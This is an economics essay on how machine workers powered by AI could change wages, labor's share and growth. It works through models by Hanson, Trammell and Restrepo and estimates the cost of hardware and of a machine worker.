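Investors add capital until its marginal product equals its cost, r + δ, so a little more capital adds nothing to output net of that cost. Workers therefore receive the entire gain in output from existing inputs. Suppose output is 100 and workers receive 70. A small improvement that adds 1 to the output from existing inputs raises total wages to 71, because competition among investors keeps the return on capital where it was.

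When there are many kinds of workers, some can lose, possibly the majority, but Caselli and Manning prove that at least one kind must gain, whatever happens to the price of investment goods. If people can move freely between occupations, all wages rise together, because the gaps between them only reflect training costs and unpleasant work. In the abstract of the published version (2019), Caselli and Manning are slightly more cautious and describe a fall in all wages as unlikely.

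They also construct a case in which the average wage falls. A new technology makes capital much more productive in consumer industries but not in the industries that make capital goods. Capital goods become more expensive. The workers who make them gain, but the workers who make consumer goods can lose more.

Hanson's model meets two of the conditions for rising wages, because its markets are competitive and its investment goods get cheaper, but it does not meet the other two. Its returns to scale are diminishing, so the owners of a fixed input, such as Caselli and Manning's example of a rare earth that robots need, can receive part of the gain from technology.

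The interest rate in Hanson's model also rises when machine workers arrive, from 9.3 to 50 percent with the values used earlier. A rising rate subtracts K × dr/dθ from the gain in wages, which can turn the gain into a loss. Caselli and Manning mention this possibility but see no clear reason for the rate to rise, because technology should not change how people discount the future. However, they compare economies that do not grow, while in Hanson's model the rate rises because growth speeds up.

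Their proof also assumes that the supply of labor is fixed. They acknowledge that robots identical to people would remove this limit, and that wages and the prices of all goods would then fall to zero in the steady state, which they call "total abundance". They say that studying this case would require a model of the transition, since no economy could get there at once.

### A constant-returns example

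A small calculation shows what can happen on the way. Suppose each unit of capital can be either equipment, E, or part of a machine worker, and one machine worker takes κ units. Output is

$$Y = E^{1/3}(H+U)^{2/3}$$

This function has constant returns. As in Trammell and Korinek's robot model, investors divide their capital so that both uses pay equally well, which happens when equipment per worker, human or machine, is κ/2. The wage and the return on capital are then

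$$w = \frac{2}{3}\left(\frac{\kappa}{2}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{\kappa}{2}\right)^{-2/3}$$

The table shows how two changes affect 100 people. Investors first add machine workers at 16 units each, plus the equipment to go with them. The price of a machine worker then drops once, to 2 units, and investors build more.

| | People only | Machine workers cost 16 | Machine workers cost 2 |
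|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Machine workers | 0 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Output | 200 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Wage | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Return on capital | 8.3% | 8.3% | 33% |
| People's wages as a share of output | 67% | 33% | 4% |

Adding machine workers at a constant price doubles the workforce and leaves the wage unchanged, just as adding 100 people who bring their own equipment would. The wage would fall if investors added no equipment, as it does in the earlier example with 65 machine workers and in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026).

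When the price of machine workers falls eightfold, the wage halves and the return on capital quadruples. Machine workers become so cheap that investors put more of their money into them and less into equipment for each worker. The economy still meets Caselli and Manning's conditions of constant returns to scale, competition and cheaper investment goods, but not their condition that the return on capital does not rise. The return has to rise because, at the old return of 8.3 percent, investors could profitably build machine workers and their equipment without limit.

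Wages can also drop when machine workers first become available. If each person has 27 units of equipment, the wage is 2. If owners could then convert 16 units of equipment into a machine worker, they would do so until the wage fell to 1.33. Hoon (2019) finds the same pattern in a model where capital can be converted in this way. The wage drops when firms adopt robots that add to labor, and it stays at the lower level as capital accumulates. If the robots instead multiply what workers can do, wages may rise or fall at first but then grow steadily.

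People who own the capital still gain, since output per person in the example rises from 2 to 16.

### Two causes of falling wages in Hanson's model

Hanson's model combines a fixed factor with a falling hardware price. His equations can separate the two effects, although the paper does not do so. The table below shows the yearly change in wages after the switch to machine workers, assuming general technology improves by 1 percent a year. In the bottom row, general capital takes over the fixed factor's share of output.

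| | Hardware price halves every two years | Hardware price constant |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-factor share of 0.23 | wages fall 35% | wages constant |
| No fixed factor | wages fall 24–28% | wages rise 1% |

Most of the fall in wages comes from cheaper hardware. Removing the fixed factor slows the fall only from 35 percent a year to 28 percent when the interest rate is 50 percent, and to 24 percent as the rate climbs. With a constant hardware price, wages stop growing but don't fall, because better technology makes up for the increased crowding of land. If technology also stopped improving, investors would keep adding machines until the return on capital fell to the rate at which people discount the future, and wages would fall with it.

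The land share therefore matters much less for the direction of wages than for the growth rate. Whether hardware gets cheaper relative to other capital, such as factories and roads, matters more. If they all became cheaper at the same rate, the relative price of a machine worker would not change, and this cause of falling wages would disappear.

### Degrees of substitution and returns to scale

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell (2025) defines full automation as machines being able to make everything people consume, using inputs that cost less than people now earn for the same work. Nearly every economic model then predicts much higher output and a much smaller share for labor. The wage is output per worker multiplied by labor's share, so it can rise or fall.

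Trammell's table shows what happens to wages when capital becomes plentiful and the technology that makes labor itself more productive stays the same.

| | Machines replace people but still complement them a little | Machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | unclear | fall |
| Constant returns | rise | unclear |
| Increasing returns | rise | rise |

Three simple production functions show how wages can rise, stay flat or fall as capital grows. Take one unit of labor and let capital grow from 100 units to 10,000. If output is (√K + √L)², the economy can grow without labor, but capital still makes workers somewhat more productive. The wage rises from 11 to 101, while labor's share of output falls from 9 percent to 1 percent. If output is K + L, the wage stays at 1. If output is √(K + L), returns are diminishing and the wage falls from 0.05 to 0.005.

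Wages do not necessarily fall when a robot can do a worker's job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell points out that the common argument that nobody would then pay the worker a decent wage assumes diminishing returns. With constant returns, the kilowatt-hour could produce as much as the worker does, so its price might rise to match the wage instead. The argument works for a single industry, where more output lowers the price of the product, but it does not automatically extend to a whole economy.

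The entry for constant returns and perfect substitution is unclear because capital can be used as either equipment or robots. Trammell derives the same wage formula as in the example above, for any exponent. Wages end up high if a robot takes a great deal of capital compared with useful equipment, because most of the new wealth then goes into equipment, and low if a robot takes little capital.

Trammell also criticizes Korinek and Suh for calculating that wages would settle at a low level in this case. They fit a production function to today's economy, then make capital and labor perfect substitutes while holding the function's share parameter constant. Trammell sees no particular reason to hold that parameter constant rather than some combination of it and the substitution parameter, and says that Korinek agreed in discussion. A different choice of what to hold constant could give any wage.

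### When one kind of capital improves faster

The table assumes that all capital improves together. Trammell's next case drops this assumption:

$$Y = A\,(1-z)K + (zK)^{\alpha}(BL)^{1-\alpha}$$

The first term is production by machines alone, and the second is production by people with equipment. A is the productivity of the machine-only sector, B is the level of the technology that helps workers, and z is the fraction of capital used alongside people. Returns are constant, and machines and people are not perfect substitutes, so according to the table, wages would rise.

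Wages can nevertheless fall to zero, because people lose equipment to the machine sector even though they don't compete directly with machines for any job. Owners move capital between the two sectors until it earns the same in both. As A rises, capital earns more in the machine sector, so owners leave people only the equipment that earns as much with them. With α equal to one third, a fourfold rise in A cuts equipment per person to an eighth and halves the wage, as in the earlier example.

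Better technology for workers can offset this. If B grows as fast as A, wages rise. Trammell notes that wages stay constant if B grows at some slower rate. With α at one third, the equation implies that this rate is half the growth rate of A.

Automation can also affect groups of workers differently. In another of Trammell's examples, machines are perfect substitutes for one group and complement another. Wages rise for the workers whom machines complement, while wages for the other group depend on technology, which more capital does not change. An economy with constant returns could therefore fully automate and raise the average wage while leaving most workers with lower pay.

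### How likely are these conditions?

In comments on Trammell's post, Matthew Barnett wrote that diminishing returns and close substitution were almost exactly the conditions in his own article on wages below subsistence. When a reader asked why he and Trammell seemed to reach such different conclusions, Barnett answered that he finds the conditions fairly plausible. Trammell replied that he was not taking a stand on their likelihood, and that he might be more pessimistic than Barnett because capital could also move away from the tools that help workers.

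Barnett puts the chance that wages will crash below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He thinks that in the short run AI workers may multiply faster than railways and other infrastructure, but they may also speed up innovation enough to keep wages up. In the long run he expects innovation to run into physical limits. Growth of only 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, land and energy become the limiting factors, as land was before the Industrial Revolution.

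The disagreement over fixed factors is partly about timing. Trammell thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation near today's conditions because natural resources receive only a small share of income, while Barnett's argument concerns an economy very different from today's.

Innovation would have to be fast to protect wages in the nearer term. In the constant-returns example, if the price of machine workers relative to equipment halved every two years, general technology would have to improve by about 11.6 percent a year to keep wages steady. Hanson assumes 1 percent. Automated research might achieve the higher rate, but wages would fall if machine workers got cheaper first.

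In October 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil wrote in *Life after work* that economic theory suggests full automation will make wages collapse. Theory alone doesn't support a claim that strong, because the claim assumes answers to Trammell's open questions. Barnett et al. also expect most people to be much better off, with income from investments and other sources replacing wages.

### Wages tied to computing power

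In Restrepo's model, computers can eventually do every job and computing power keeps growing. Its wage rule is much like Hanson's, but the model does not predict that wages will collapse.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while arts and crafts are probably supplementary. Computers eventually take on all bottleneck work, because output would otherwise be limited to what a fixed number of people could support. People may still do some of this work alongside computers.

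If all work is a bottleneck and everyone has the same skills, output approaches

$$Y = v\,(Q + cH)$$

where Q is total computing power, c is the computing power needed to replace one person, and v is the output that one more unit of computing power adds. The wage is vc, the value of the computing power that a worker saves. Suppose replacing a worker takes 10 units and each adds $5,000 of output a year. The wage is then $50,000, however much computing power the economy has.

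Labor's share of income is cH/(Q + cH), which approaches zero as Q grows. With 100 workers and 1,000 units of computing power, people receive half of all income. With 99,000 units, they receive 1 percent, though their wage is the same. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that labor would instead keep a constant share in a Cobb-Douglas economy if even one essential physical task remained impossible to automate.

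People may keep doing supplementary work, but at a wage below the cost of the computing power that could replace them. If they earned more, firms would automate the work.

In both models, the wage equals the rent on the machinery that could do a person's job. In Hanson's model, the rent falls because each additional machine has less equipment and land to work with. In Restrepo's, labor and computing power are the only inputs and returns are constant. Ten times as much computing power eventually produces ten times as much output, so additional units don't become less valuable. Cheaper chips therefore increase the amount of computing power without lowering its rent.

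Better software does not necessarily lower wages either. If the computing power needed for every job halved, each unit of computing power would produce twice as much, and the wage, vc, would stay the same. If the requirement halved in only one small occupation, its wage would fall by almost half unless its workers could move to other work.

### Whether workers end up better off

To prove that total wages never fall below their starting level, Restrepo compares the AI economy with one that has no computing power. If 1 percent of workers moved into a zone without AI, they would produce there what they would have produced before AI existed. The rest of the economy would lose what those workers now add, which equals their current wages. Competitive markets already use everyone as productively as possible, so the move cannot raise total output. Current wages must therefore be at least as high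 as the old ones.

The argument fails if the zone needs something that is also in demand in the AI economy. Restrepo acknowledges this for land and other scarce resources, and the constant-returns example shows that it also applies to ordinary equipment. Before machine workers, each person used 8 units of equipment to produce 2 units of output. Once the return on capital rises to 33 percent, renting those 8 units costs 2.67, more than the person could produce with them. People who own their equipment can still do well, since they can rent it out for 2.67 and also earn a wage of 0.67. Restrepo makes a similar point about land, which is that total income from everything except computing power rises even if wages fall.

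Even where total wages rise, individual workers may lose. If a shortage of computing power limits automation, total wages rise smoothly, although pay in a given occupation may fall for a time while machines take over some of its tasks. If software is the limit, wages change suddenly. Once an occupation's last task can be automated, its workers lose the extra pay they earned for being irreplaceable, and their wage drops to the value of the computing power that can replace them.

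In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue that workers could earn more than they would in an economy with no automation and still earn less than they do in today's partly automated one. Workers who now earn a premium for tasks that computers can't do could lose it. The comment cites evidence that wages have fallen when automation mainly took over workers' most expert tasks.

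Thompson and colleagues also doubt constant returns. Scarce materials may limit growth. Restrepo's function covers what people want as well as what firms produce, and people spend differently as they get richer, for instance on health care and entertainment. They may also have enough of some goods. Doubling everything would then not double its value to them. People may also want a human to do the work, as in sport, where it is hard to say how much computing power could replace an athlete.

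Labor's share is a poor guide to wages in today's economy too. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that a falling labor share accounted for 16 percent of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because output per hour rose by more than enough to compensate. It concludes that further automation should raise average wages in all twelve rich countries studied. But the formula uses the logarithm of capital per working hour, so the estimate depends on whether capital is counted in dollars or in thousands of dollars. The paper's theoretical point, that a smaller share can go with a higher wage under constant returns and competition, is safer.

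### A checklist for claims about wages

These questions help in judging a claim that machine workers will raise or lower wages:

- What are machine workers getting cheaper relative to? Wages are at risk if their price falls faster than the price of the equipment that people use.
- Does production need something that investors cannot add to, such as land? If so, more machines can lower wages even at a constant price.
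- Does the argument hold the interest rate constant? A higher return on capital can absorb the gain that would otherwise go to workers.
- How fast does technology that helps workers improve? It can outweigh the other effects, but the claim should give a rate.
- Is the comparison with today, with an economy that has no automation, or with the moment before the last task is automated?
- Does the claim concern the average wage, every worker's wage, labor's share or people's total income? Each can move in a different direction.
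- Does competition stay the same? Caselli and Manning find that constant profit margins need not change their results, but rising margins can lower wages.

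## How cheap a machine worker is and how fast it gets cheaper

Hanson assumes that the price of hardware halves every two years, and this decline produces most of the growth after the switch to machine workers. The table shows growth recalculated from the growth equation with only the speed of the price decline changed. Hanson's paper gives only the two-year case.

| Hardware price halves | Continuous decline per year | Growth after the switch | Doubling time |
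|---|---|---|---|
| every year | 69% | 86% | 10 months |
| every two years | 35% | 45% | 18 months |
| every three years | 23% | 31% | 2.2 years |
| every five years | 14% | 21% | 3.4 years |
| never | 0 | 4.3% | 16 years |

Each extra percentage point of yearly decline in hardware prices adds about 1.2 percentage points of growth, because the equation divides hardware's share of 0.27 by the fixed-factor share of 0.23.

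The 4.3 percent in the last row matches the growth rate before machine workers by coincidence. That earlier rate includes a contribution from the falling price of ordinary computers, without which it would be only 2.9 percent. Machine workers at a constant price would therefore raise growth by about half. A tenfold speedup requires hardware prices to keep falling, at least in an economy where the fixed factor matters as much as it does in Hanson's.

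### Computing per dollar

By Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2023 to 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 percent more computing each year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. The uncertainty range is 36 to 66 percent a year. With the 49 percent estimate, the growth equation gives growth of 51 percent and a doubling time of 16 months. With the uncertainty range, it gives doubling times of 13 to 21 months.

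Hanson's two-year figure from the 1990s has therefore held up well. Nvidia's GB300 chip delivers about 37 times as much computing per dollar as the company's P100 did nine years earlier, in 2016. This longer comparison also implies a doubling every 1.7 years.

The gains have been uneven, however. Computing per dollar rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The estimates are based on the chips' top theoretical speed and leave out the cost of the rest of the server. Google's and Amazon's chips look especially cheap because Epoch AI counts what the two companies pay their manufacturers, not what an outside buyer would pay.

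### How software enters the price

Computing per dollar corresponds directly to P, the price of a unit of hardware. But a unit of machine labor in Hanson's model is the hardware needed to do one person's work, and better software reduces that amount. If a person's work takes c units of computing and each unit costs p, a machine worker costs p × c. Its price falls at the rate of hardware progress plus the rate of software progress.

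The price of running an AI model at a fixed level of ability reflects both. It is a charge for use, so it corresponds to the rental cost of a machine worker, which falls as fast as the purchase price during steady growth.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the cost of achieving a given test score with an AI model changed from April 2024 to November 2025. It calculates each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processed in a test by the lowest available price per token. Among the models with the best scores for their price, the cost of a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell each year to between a fifth and a tenth of its level the year before. Earlier estimates of declines of up to 1,000-fold a year used the price per token, which doesn't account for newer models using many more tokens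 to answer a question.

Some of the decline came from sellers cutting their profit margins, which they cannot do forever. To exclude this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run, where competition already keeps margins thin. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a threefold gain each year from software.

A threefold software gain on top of Epoch AI's hardware trend would raise growth in Hanson's model to about 170 percent a year, with output doubling every five months. This assumes that the software gain helps machine workers but not ordinary computers. I would not read this as a forecast, because the software trend covers 19 months and differs greatly by level of ability. The cost of reaching the highest science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Software may improve quickly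 just after a model first reaches an ability and slowly later. If the cost of machine workers fell only 1.7-fold a year, output would double in about a year.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the most capable models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because they are larger and do more reasoning. So the first machine able to do a particular job may cost far more than the person who does it, though it would not stay that expensive for long. In an earlier example, a machine worker that cost ten times the wage took about six years to fall to the wage at Hanson's rate of decline. If the cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year, that would take 12 to 17 months.

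### Estimating the cost of one machine worker

Nobody knows how much computing power a machine needs to do everything a person can do at work. Erdil and Besiroglu use Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that matching the human brain takes 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, and then ask what hardware of that speed costs.

They base their estimate on Nvidia's H100 chip, which they price at $30,000 and rate at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They assume it runs at 40 percent of this speed on average, or 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough for 1.6 workers. That comes to $18,750 per worker, which they lower to about $15,000 by rounding up the amount of computing a dollar buys.

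Their notes also list a $30,000 energy bill over three years, but the $15,000 cost excludes it. Including it would raise the cost to $37,500. However, the bill seems far too large, because a chip uses about $2,600 of power in three years at the electricity cost worked out earlier. Leaving energy out therefore makes little difference.

The chip's speed is a bigger problem, because Nvidia's figure of 4 × 10¹⁵ applies when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip. Epoch AI's data imply half that speed for ordinary calculations, which doubles the cost of a worker. Chips have improved enough since 2023 to make up for this. The chips for one machine worker cost about $14,000 at the average computing per dollar that buyers got at the end of 2025, again assuming 40 percent use.

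Other adjustments are larger. Chips need servers, networks and buildings, which might double the cost. Carlsmith's higher estimate for the brain, 10¹⁶ operations a second, would multiply it by ten. But the calculation is for a machine that runs 168 hours a week. A person who works 40 hours does less than a quarter as much, so replacing one full-time employee would cost about $3,300. Software could raise or lower the cost, since a program might use computing less or more efficiently than a brain does.

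A machine worker also needs a body to do physical jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial robot that does work such as spot welding. They expect robots to get cheaper as factories make more of them, but for now the body would cost about seven times as much as the chips.

### What a day of work costs

A worker paid $50,000 a year costs about $200 for each of 250 working days. The rental price of a chip can be compared with that wage because it already includes electricity, buildings and the owner's profit. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the posted prices of 75 providers. In November 2026, the median price for chips released from 2020 to 2023, which include the H100, was $1.60 an hour.

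At that rent, computing power equal to the brain estimate costs about $2 an hour, or $16 for an eight-hour day. If software used hardware as efficiently as a brain does, a machine worker at a desk job would cost 8 percent of the wage.

Actual AI systems can use far more computing than this. Gundlach and colleagues cite a cost of about $3,000 per task for OpenAI's o3 model, run at a high setting in 2024 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. One puzzle cost as much as 15 days of the $50,000 worker's time. If the price of that performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, the same puzzle would cost $30 to $120 in late 2026. A person who solved it in five minutes would still cost only about $2.

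An AI agent costs the same as the $50,000 worker if it spends $200 on each day's work, enough for 125 hours on a chip at $1.60 an hour. Whether the agent is cheaper depends on how many attempts it needs and how much it reasons on each, which vary by task. In Hanson's second model, this variation partly explains why jobs lie at different distances from the border.

### When a constant price is low enough

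Erdil and Besiroglu use their cost estimate to ask whether growth could exceed 30 percent a year without any further fall in hardware prices. Their production function is

$$Y = A\,L^{0.7}K^{0.3}$$

where L counts people and machine workers together. The economy saves a fraction s of its output. Growth is fastest when 70 percent of the savings pay for machine workers and 30 percent for other capital. If a machine worker costs c̄ dollars to add, the steady growth rate is

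$$g = 0.54\,\frac{A\,s}{\bar c^{\,0.7}}$$

To find A, they fit the production function to the United States in 2019, with output of $20 trillion, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. This gives a value of about 2,337, so g = 1,262 s/c̄^0.7. Growth exceeds 30 percent when

$$\bar c \le \$150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}$$

With a saving rate of 20 percent, s^(10/7) is 0.10 and the threshold is $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate equals this threshold. The table applies their formula to other costs.

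| Assumption | Cost per worker | Growth if the economy saves 20% | Saving needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | $15,000 | 30% | 20% |
| Average AI chips, end of 2025 | $14,000 | 32% | 19% |
| The same, doubled for the rest of the data center | $28,000 | 20% | 31% |
| 2025 chips and the higher brain estimate | $140,000 | 6% | 95% |
| 2025 chips and a $100,000 robot | $114,000 | 7% | 82% |
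| 2025 chips, counting the longer working week | $3,300 | 87% | 7% |

A machine that does only desk work passes the test under fairly ordinary conditions, but one that needs a robot fails with today's robots. A robot that worked around the clock would come much closer to passing, since it could do the work of about four people.

The formula also ignores wear, even though Erdil and Besiroglu's cost estimate assumes that a chip runs for three years, so about a third of the chips would need replacing every year. If other capital wore out at 5 percent a year, a $15,000 worker and 20 percent saving would give growth of about 9 percent, not 30. Reaching 30 percent would take a saving rate of about 35 percent (both are calculations from their equations). They acknowledge in a note that saving would have to double to 40 percent if all capital wore out at about 30 percent a year. China has invested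 more than that, but most countries invest much less.

A constant price allows 30 percent growth here but only 4.3 percent in Hanson's model because the two models assume different returns to scale. Erdil and Besiroglu assume constant returns, so a cheaper worker means permanently faster growth. Hanson assumes diminishing returns, so a lower price gives a burst of growth that fades, and growth stays faster only if the price keeps falling.

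### Getting the hardware

Both models assume that investors can buy any number of machine workers at the going price. This is a strong assumption. If the American economy of 2019 saved 20 percent of its output and spent 70 percent of those savings on machine workers, it would order $2.8 trillion worth in the first year. At $15,000 each, that is 187 million workers, more than the number of people it employed. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves estimate that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could run at most about 100 million machine workers.

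Buyers worldwide spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, up from $39 billion in 2023, according to Epoch AI's quarterly figures. The 2025 total was a fourteenth of the $2.8 trillion. Adjusted for improvements in chips, the amount of computing sold rose almost fourfold in 2024 and threefold in 2025. Hanson's model requires the hardware supply to grow about 2.2-fold a year after the switch. The chip industry grew faster than that in both years, although from a very small base.

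In 2026 the expansion ran into a shortage of memory chips. Gangwar (2026), writing for Android Authority, reports the December forecast of the market research firm IDC. Supply agreements and AI orders take about half of the available capacity for memory and storage chips, so phone and personal computer makers compete for the rest. IDC expects the average phone to cost 29 percent more in 2026 than in 2025 and another 16.5 percent more in 2027. It expects sales of phones priced below $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to 180 million in 2027.

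In Hanson's model, machine workers and ordinary computers share one price, but orders for one never raise the price of the other. In the memory market, orders for either use raise the price for both, because capacity is fixed in the short run. If half the memory is already committed to AI, diverting all the rest from phones and PCs would double AI's supply once, which covers about ten months of the growth in Hanson's economy. Further growth would require new plants.

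IDC expects the shortage to last until at least the second half of 2028, when new production capacity starts up, according to InternetUA's *Смартфони знову подорожчають* (2026). AI and servers will probably get the new supply first, and Gangwar cites industry sources who think the shortage could last until 2029 or 2030. Counting from December 2026, the shortage would last at least another 19 months. At the growth rate in Hanson's model, the stock of computers would multiply by about 3.5 in 19 months.

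AI hardware has also become more expensive. Nvidia is raising some prices by more than 15 percent on systems shipped from early 2027, including those with its flagship chips, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). Morganbesser's *Nvidia says it’s raising some prices more than 15%* (2026) gives soaring memory costs as the reason. A 15 percent rise cancels about four months of progress at Epoch AI's trend, so by itself it would only slightly delay the fall in hardware prices.

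Rents have moved further from the model. Sarı finds that the median hourly rent for the H100's group rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. If the rental cost had halved every two years, it would have fallen to about 66 cents. The median for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 to $5.45, though some of this increase probably reflects more powerful chips joining the listings. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* likewise describes customers struggling to find large groups of chips to rent.

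Wages fall to the rental cost of a machine only if investors can keep adding machines. When they cannot, owners of existing machines can charge more than the rental cost, and people competing with those machines can earn more too. A shortage of hardware would therefore keep wages above that cost until new factories opened.

### How much delays slow growth

Erdil and Besiroglu add delays to a simple model in which output is proportional to capital. New investment does not take effect at once but catches up gradually with what people save. With J for the investment that has taken effect and T for the average delay in years, their equations are

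$$K' = J, \qquad J' = \frac{sY - J}{T}, \qquad Y = AK$$

If growth without delays would be g₀, the steady rate g solves

$$g\,(1 + gT) = g_0$$

The table gives the solutions for three growth rates. They are only a rough guide to Hanson's economy, which has several kinds of capital and falling hardware prices.

| Growth without delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay | Five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
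| 30% | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| 45% | 34% | 29% | 22% |
| 170% | 90% | 71% | 49% |

A two-year delay of this kind cuts 30 percent growth by almost a third, which takes it below Erdil and Besiroglu's own threshold, so they understate the effect of such delays when they describe it as minor. Even long delays leave growth several times faster than today's. Delays also shrink the differences between forecasts. Without delays, the software trend makes growth almost four times as fast as in Hanson's baseline, but with a five-year delay it is little more than twice as fast.

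Erdil and Besiroglu cite China as evidence that physical capital can grow quickly. China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and peaked at about 15 percent. They argue that 30 percent is only twice that peak, and that AI would help build the capital. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because China could buy equipment and copy methods from richer countries, while a world economy growing at 30 percent would have to make all its own equipment.

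Power stations and robots would have to multiply along with chips. If each machine worker drew 1,000 watts, as in the earlier electricity example, the 187 million ordered in the first year would need 187 gigawatts continuously. In Hanson's economy, the number of machine workers more than doubles every year, so the second year would require at least another 187 gigawatts. A shortage of robots would keep machines out of physical jobs even if chips were plentiful.

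Land and energy would run short much later. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use, and that cities and other built-up areas cover less than 2 percent of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow at least 100-fold before either ran out, even without better efficiency. At 45 percent growth that would take about ten years, so for most of the first decade growth would be limited more by how fast factories and power stations could be built.

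## Tasks that machines do not take over

Even if machine workers become cheap, people may keep some jobs because machines can't do them or because customers want a person. Hanson allows for this in a variation on the first model. After the switch to machine workers, human labor's share of output falls from 25 percent to 5 percent instead of to zero. Output then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, which means growth of 31 percent a year instead of 45.

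The remaining 5 percent matters more for wages than for growth. People end up in jobs that machines do not take over, where together they always earn 5 percent of output. Their wages therefore rise as fast as output per person, about 30 percent a year.

Wages would still fall at first, according to a calculation from the model's equations that is not in Hanson's paper. Before the switch, a fifth of people work in the human-only jobs. The others move into those jobs as machines undercut them, and until everyone has moved, the wage equals the rental cost of a machine. If growth reaches its new rate immediately and the interest rate stays constant, the wage halves in about two years and regains its old level about four and a half years after the switch. Ten years after the switch, the wage is five times its old level and output per person is about 26 times its old level.

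### What could keep a share for people

Hanson's example is status, since customers may value being served by a human rather than a machine imitation. With the interest rates used earlier, people consume about 37 percent of output, so they would have to spend roughly a seventh of their consumption on human service for it to make up 5 percent of output. That seems possible for a rich population, but only if people still care who serves them when an equally good machine costs almost nothing.

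*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives examples of work that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades, including calming a dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, teaching kindergarten and playing professional sport. The electrician's job is safe only until robots get better, but the athlete's may be safe for much longer because spectators want to watch people, even if robots could run faster.

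Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that a dislike of AI-made goods and services would do much to stop growth. They think people who raise this objection may not be taking seriously the idea of an AI that can flexibly do a wide range of human work. A preference for humans also has an effect only where customers can tell whether a human did the work, which is easier with a waiter than with a bookkeeper. Much of the remaining human service might be what Restrepo calls supplementary work, which the economy can grow without.

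The human share stays at 5 percent because of the Cobb-Douglas function, in which every job keeps its share of output however scarce or plentiful its inputs become. The human share would instead shrink toward zero if customers readily accepted machines as human service got more expensive, and it would grow if they insisted on people.

### When a cheaper input loses its share

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, measures how buyers respond to a change in relative prices. If machine-made work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to human work, buyers use about σ percent more of it relative to human work. When σ is one, the extra quantity offsets the lower price, so each kind of work keeps the same share of spending. When σ is below one, the share spent on machine-made work falls as it gets cheaper.

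The usual function with a constant elasticity is

$$Y = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i and αᵢ is its weight. As σ approaches one, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. At one half, it reduces to 1/Y = Σ αᵢ/Yᵢ, which is easy to work with by hand.

In an example with two equally weighted tasks and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output is 1 when both tasks are at 1. If machines increase the first task tenfold, output rises to 1.82, and the first task's share of income falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. Output can never reach 2, however much of the first task machines supply, because the second task is a weak link that limits the total. Under Cobb-Douglas, the tenfold increase would raise output to 3.16, and further increases would raise it without limit.

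If an input that earns a share s of income becomes unlimited while everything else stays fixed, output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

The table gives this factor for three cases. These are calculations from the formula.

| Inputs that become unlimited | Share that stays fixed | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
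| A single input with a 2% share | 98% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | no limit |
| Everything except Hanson's fixed factor | 23% | 1.9 | 4.3 | 82 | no limit |
| Everything except human-only jobs | 5% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution is one half, an unlimited supply of an input with a 2 percent share raises output by only 2 percent. If inputs with a 23 percent share stay fixed, an unlimited supply of everything else raises output to at most about 4.3 times its original level. Hanson's economy, growing at 45 percent a year, would pass that level in a little over three years. Better general technology would raise this limit, but only slowly at Hanson's rate of 1 percent a year.

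The ceiling on output depends greatly on the share of income that fixed inputs earn at the start. If they earned only the 3 percent that natural resources earn today, and the elasticity of substitution were one half, output could rise to at most about 33 times its starting level.

### What happened to spending on computers

The large fall in computer prices allows a test of the Cobb-Douglas assumption. Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income going to information technology rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. They take this as a sign that the elasticity of substitution is below one.

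If the price of computing halved every two years from 2000 to 2024, it fell about 4,000-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no new uses for computers, their share of income would have dropped below 0.1 percent. Even if the average price of information technology, including software, fell only tenfold, the share would have dropped to about 1.4 percent. Computers probably kept most of their share by taking over new tasks.

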